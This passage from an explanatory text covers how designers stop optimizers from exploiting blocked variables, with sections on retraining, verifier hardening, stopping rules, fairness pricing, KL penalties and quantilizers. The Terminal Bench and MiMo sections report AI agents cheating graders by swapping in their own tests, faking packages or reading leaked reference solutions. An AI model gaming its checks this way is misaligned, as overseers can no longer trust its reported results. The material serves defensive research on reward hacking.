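The designer should retrain the optimizer after adding the block. In the opening worked example, the finished model gives the proxy K no weight, so deleting Z from it would leave it predicting 0 for everybody, and the gap between the groups would disappear. Only retraining the model without Z reveals that it can use K to restore 64% of the gap.

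The two runs should otherwise be as similar as possible, with the same data, starting point and amount of training. Training involves chance, so the designer needs several runs of each kind to tell a real difference from luck. The designer also needs to measure legitimate performance in each run, because a system that does nothing would pass a test that measured only harm.

### Strengthening the optimizer

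A block may seem to work only because the optimizer hasn't searched hard enough. The designer can strengthen the search by training longer, using a more capable model, or telling the model about the block. They can also start with an agent that already knows how to cheat, as Farquhar and colleagues did with MONA.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested blocks on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of work done through a computer's command line. They first moved the program that grades each task into a separate sandbox, which received only the agent's output. A model called GPT-5.6-Luna then repeatedly attacked the grader and repaired the weaknesses it found. Finally, they asked stronger models to earn full marks by cheating. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded:

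| State of the tasks | Solved when asked to do the task | Cheated without help | Cheated with a list of known exploits | Cheated while able to read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Grader isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Grader isolated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The finished block is very effective against the first two kinds of attack. The last column shows that an attacker who knows how the grader works still succeeds most of the time, and that isolation alone hardly affects such an attacker. When GPT-5.6-Sol could read the grader, it cheated 82.4% of the time before isolation and 89.9% after.

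The relevant column depends on the system. An agent that tries a task once, with no access to the grader's code, resembles the attacker in the second or third column. Reinforcement learning can make an agent more like the attacker in the last column, because each reward gives the agent some information about the grader.

### Searching for open routes

In the same research, Zeng and colleagues asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and found exploits in 22% of the tasks. Some had several. In one, an agent could fool the grader with fake packages, processes or program files, so fixing one weakness would have left the others open.

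This is a reason to search again after every repair. Zeng and colleagues compared their method of repeated repairs with a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks. Opus 5, reading the grader, still cheated 83.3% of the time after the single repair, but 63.1% after repeated ones. Without the checks that protect honest solutions, the single repair reduced cheating to 72.5%, but honest success also fell from 93.8% to 83.0%.

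Xiaomi's researchers did a similar search before training their MiMo models, as *MiMo-V2.6* describes. They first removed later project versions, build logs and leftover program files from the training environments and cut off network access. They then gave a dedicated hack agent examples of exploits from earlier experiments, such as copying a solution from a cache, and had it search for both these and new ones. It found many exploits that had not appeared in training and that the clean-up had missed. The researchers blocked these and ran the agent again, repeatedly finding further weaknesses, until it could no longer find an exploit in any environment.

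This final pass shows only that one agent, with its particular abilities and budget, failed to find an exploit, not that none exists. The researchers expected that the model might discover new shortcuts as training changed it. They kept auditing its attempts and gave no reward to confirmed hacks. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, but with about 25,000 attempts per training step, 2% would be 500 hacks per step. Hacks the auditors missed would add to that number.

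*Avalon-M1* (2026) later reported a leak in a MiMo coding environment, which stored the reference solutions in a branch of the version history that the agent could read. The hack agent may never have screened that copy of the environment, so the leak doesn't prove that its search failed. The Avalon developers had also audited their own environments before training, but still made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

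To find shortcuts in a classifier, the designer changes a suspected cue and measures how much the model's score moves. The designer needs a suitable comparison, because any large edit to an image may change the score. Alavi at first compared suspected shortcuts with simple changes such as cropping or recolouring. By that standard, 10 of 30 harmless edits also looked like shortcuts. The number fell to zero when Alavi compared each suspected edit with a harmless edit of the same kind, such as replacing a lake with a different lake.

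### Deciding when to stop

Without a stopping rule, designers can keep repairing and retesting until a test happens to find nothing. Suppose one exploit remains, and each search has a 30% chance of finding it. A single search misses it 70% of the time, but ten independent searches all miss it only 3% of the time. Designers should decide beforehand how many searches must find nothing, how strong the attacker must be, how large an effect is acceptable and how much legitimate performance they are willing to lose.

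If an attack fails n times in a row and the attempts are independent, its true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 300 failures suggest a rate below 1%. In a training run with 25,000 attempts per step, a 1% rate would still produce 250 hacks per step. To show that the rate is below one in 25,000, the designer would need about 75,000 failed attempts. Even that result would apply only to the attacker in the test, since a better one might succeed every time.

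Alavi compares two stopping rules for classifiers. Under the less demanding rule, the developer stops when no single edit changes the model's answer. This can be too early, as it was in some runs with eight shortcuts. Under the stricter rule, the developer stops only when no suspected edit moves the model's score more than a harmless edit does. In the simplified linear model, a developer following the stricter rule never stops too early as long as the candidates include every shortcut in use, but may cover more shortcuts than necessary.

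### An audited certificate

Statistics can turn some of these tests into a guarantee. Alavi's certificate puts an upper limit on a classifier's error rate when a cue changes, such as the background of a photograph. It rests on a simple observation: a model can misclassify an edited image only if it misclassified the original or if the edit changed its answer. For one kind of edit, the limit is

e + s₁ + (c + s₂)/(1 − d).

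Here e is the error rate on ordinary images, c is the share of accepted edits that change the model's answer, and d is the audit's upper limit on the share of accepted edits that are faulty, for example because they replaced the bird along with the background. Dividing by 1 − d allows for the case where every changed answer came from a valid edit. The other two terms allow for sampling error. For 95% confidence, each is √(ln 60/(2n)), where n is the number of images in the sample.

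| Term | What the developer observes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| e | 40 errors in 2,000 ordinary images | 2.0% |
| s₁ | Allowance for 2,000 images | 3.2% |
| c | 60 changed answers in 2,000 accepted edits | 3.0% |
| s₂ | Allowance for 2,000 edits | 3.2% |
| d | No faulty edits in an audit of 100 | 4.0% |

The limit is 2.0 + 3.2 + 6.2/0.96 = 11.7%. More than half of this comes from the allowances for chance, and ten times as many images and edits would reduce the limit to about 7.2%. A poor audit raises the limit, which would be 17.6% with the original samples if d were 50%.

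With several kinds of edit, the developer uses the largest of the last terms, with slightly larger allowances because more estimates have to be right. The limit then holds for any mixture of ordinary images and images with one valid edit each, but it doesn't cover images in which both the background and the watermark have changed. The limit also applies only to the average error. If random replacement makes the background misleading in half of the edited images, an average error of 11.7% could mean 23.4% in that half.

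The certificate does not cover shortcuts outside the tested family. If the model relies on a colour tint and the edits change only backgrounds, the tint will still indicate the right answer throughout the test. The model could fail on almost every image with a misleading tint without violating the certificate. Alavi shows that no analysis of ordinary data alone could fill this gap, because two causal explanations can fit the same data but imply that different cues will remain reliable.

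The guarantee also requires the developer to choose the model and certify it on different data, and the auditors to judge each edit correctly. The automatic checker that accepts edits must be no more likely to reject edits that would fool the model than other edits.

In Alavi's experiments with cats and dogs, the certificate always held, with an average limit of 40% and a measured error of 27%. On photographs of birds, the limits were 7.8% to 8.9% and the measured errors 1.6% to 1.8%, so the limits were correct but loose. The audit also rejected an edit that had replaced the bird in all 50 images checked. Without the audit, training on such edits lowered accuracy in the worst group from 98.2% to 85.6%.

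### Constraining the outcome

If the test shows that the optimizer has rerouted, the designer can impose a condition on its decisions. This works without identifying the proxies, because the condition applies whichever ones the system uses. For example, *equalised odds* requires that, among people with the same true outcome, the system's decisions are right equally often in every group.

Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would default, in both groups. These rates satisfy equalised odds. If 90% of one group and 70% of the other would repay, the lender approves 73% of the first group and 59% of the second. A designer who wants equal approval rates needs a different condition, *demographic parity*. Equalised odds is hard to verify in lending because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

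Insurance has a method aimed specifically at proxies. A study with a co-author at Bayes Business School proposes *discrimination-free pricing*, which has two steps. The insurer first estimates the cost of insuring each person from all the available information, including the protected attribute. It then averages over that attribute, using the same weights for everyone:

price(x) = Σ w(z) × cost(x, z).

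Here x is the permitted information, z is a possible value of the protected attribute, and w(z) is its weight. An ordinary model that ignores gender in effect uses different weights for builders, because most of them are men. With fixed weights, occupation can no longer carry information about gender into the price. If half of all drivers are men, the car insurance example gives these prices above the base rate:

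| Driver | Gender allowed | Gender removed | Discrimination-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male builder | £450 | £430 | £250 |
| Female builder | £50 | £430 | £250 |
| Other man | £400 | £180 | £200 |
| Other woman | £0 | £180 | £200 |

Builders now pay £50 more than other drivers, which is the amount their occupation adds to the insurer's costs. The average gap between men and women was £45 when gender was removed and is now £9, which is the part that rerouting didn't cause.

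The researchers tested for the problem on data from a car insurer and found that a standard model would overcharge young members of one minority ethnic group. But the remedy requires the information that the insurer isn't supposed to use, which raises privacy concerns. They developed a version that needs this information from only a small subset of customers. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) studies another option, in which the insurer has only deliberately altered records. If each record shows a customer's true gender with a probability of 75%, and 60% of the records say "man", the insurer can estimate that the true share of men is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.50 = 70%, without knowing any individual's gender for certain.

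Discrimination-free prices can also conflict with equality between groups, as with the remaining £9. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) describes a case where permitted information fully explains costs, so the protected attribute adds nothing. Even then, the natural price fails the three most popular tests of group fairness. A regulator therefore has to choose between removing the effect of proxies and equalising results, since an insurer may be unable to do both.

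Sometimes an organisation can constrain outcomes without giving its developers the protected attribute. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a separate team that has the attribute trains a model to estimate each person's probability of belonging to a group. Developers then use these probabilities to compare error rates between groups.

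Estimated probabilities of group membership must not be rounded to yes or no. Suppose group members make up 60% of one neighbourhood and 40% of another of the same size, and a credit model errs for 10% of people in the first and 20% in the second, regardless of group. The true error rates are 14% for members and 16% for everyone else. A developer who labelled everyone in the first neighbourhood a member and everyone in the second a non-member would calculate 10% and 20%. Counting each person in the first neighbourhood as 0.6 of a member and each person in the second as 0.4 would give the correct figures. But if the model also erred more often for members than for non-members in the same neighbourhood, this method would miss that difference. Diana and colleagues reduce this risk by training the estimates to reproduce the true error rates for a whole class of possible models.

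### Isolating the variable

Physical isolation puts the variable where the system can't read or change it. It can work even against uses nobody predicted. For example, moving the grader to a separate sandbox stopped most of Opus 5's attacks with known exploits, without reducing honest performance.

But some information has to cross the boundary for the system to be useful. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, the separate sandbox still received the agent's whole working folder, so the agent could replace the genuine tests with its own. The first repair was to transfer only the file that the agent had to edit.

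Copies of the variable can also defeat a block. *AuraForge* (2026), on training agents to write secure code, explains why published fixes survive inside coding environments. Developers first install the fixed version of a project so that all its parts work together, then restore only the project's own files to their earlier state. One extreme case involved *requests*, a widely used Python library. Python's package installer, *pip*, contains its own copy of requests, so every installation of pip includes the fix. The only remedy was to remove pip, which is acceptable when the tests don't need it.

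Isolation is least useful when the system has to affect the variable to do its job. For example, a recommender has to show people posts, and those posts can influence their opinions.

### Breaking the correlation

A proxy becomes useless for inferring the blocked variable if the two are unrelated in the training data. The designer can arrange this by editing examples or running experiments, such as the mace lessons for randomly chosen players. This keeps the proxy available for legitimate uses, but the designer has to know which correlation to break.

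Recent results are mixed. Alavi used a language model to suggest shortcuts from a classifier's mistakes and a generative model to edit the images. This improved accuracy in the worst group on five of six benchmarks. On the sixth, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training.

A designer who can't tell which correlations matter might try to break all the ones they suspect. In a language task, Alavi applied twelve kinds of rewriting equally during training, and accuracy on a test designed to expose shortcuts rose from 59.0% to 64.7%. Using only the rewrites that seemed relevant gave 62.8% at best. It is much harder to change people's circumstances this way than to edit sentences. A lender, for example, can't randomly assign its customers to neighbourhoods.

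### Limiting optimization pressure

The designer can also leave the objective alone and limit how hard the system pursues it. Chatbot developers commonly penalise *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the chatbot's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The penalty limits rerouting through every route, including those nobody has listed.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that chatbots trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty was unnecessary when the researchers retrained the reward model to give lower scores to unfamiliar answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits how much a model can learn. It proposes steering training towards solutions where small changes to the model hardly affect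 the reward, because the reward tends to be more accurate there.

The protection also depends on how large the reward model's errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if extreme errors are common enough, a chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty without becoming any more useful. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in t² by more than t points, and so overrates one in 100 million by more than 10,000 points. A chatbot that gave answers from this last group 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before would gain at least 100 points on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.13. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same change would require a divergence of about 500,000. Kwa and colleagues examined existing reward models and found errors of the less dangerous kind,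 but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on single actions were hard to tune in some simulations of longer tasks, because a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking also prevented improvement. They penalised unfamiliar situations instead.

Jessica Taylor, who devised the formula for ignoring one channel, also proposed the *quantilizer*. It scores the actions a trusted base policy might take, keeps the highest-scoring fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that policy. If the base policy does something disastrous once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% does so at most once in 100, while an agent that always chose the highest-scoring action might do so every time.

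This guarantee doesn't require the designer to know which actions are disastrous, but it weakens with repetition. At a risk of 1% per decision, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions is 63%. The guarantee also depends on a base policy that rarely does harm. If 2% of a coding agent's ordinary attempts are hacks and these score highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% will choose only hacks.

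*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the benefit and the main weakness of a limit. In a small mathematical example, increasing optimization of one proxy raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. A method that could change the system's behaviour only within a fixed budget ended with a true reward of 0.60. With another proxy, whose flaw lay close to the original behaviour, the same method reduced the true reward to 0.04 while the proxy reached 0.87.

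A limit therefore works best when someone can measure the true result often enough to notice it starting to fall. Wang and colleagues describe *early stopping*, where developers end training when warning signs appear, but note that weaker optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward.

### No longer optimizing the quantity

The last choice is to stop using the quantity as an objective. With the second proxy in that example, even limited optimization made things worse than the original behaviour. More generally, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. Ignoring the proxy would be better in that case. The paper also proves that some proxy can improve on present performance if the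 agent's capabilities are limited enough, so in less capable systems a limit may be better than giving up the objective.

Stopping also gives up the benefits. With the first proxy, moderate optimization had more than doubled the true reward. Some organisations have no real alternative: a lender, for example, has to estimate the risk of default in some way. A recommender company has more freedom. It could stop training on long-term engagement and show posts in chronological order, while still recording engagement to see how much it falls.

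The company would also have to change how it chooses which system to release. Suppose it removes engagement from the training objective but builds twenty versions of the recommender and releases the one with the highest engagement. It is still optimizing for engagement, and this can favour a version that changes users' opinions even if nobody trained it to do so.
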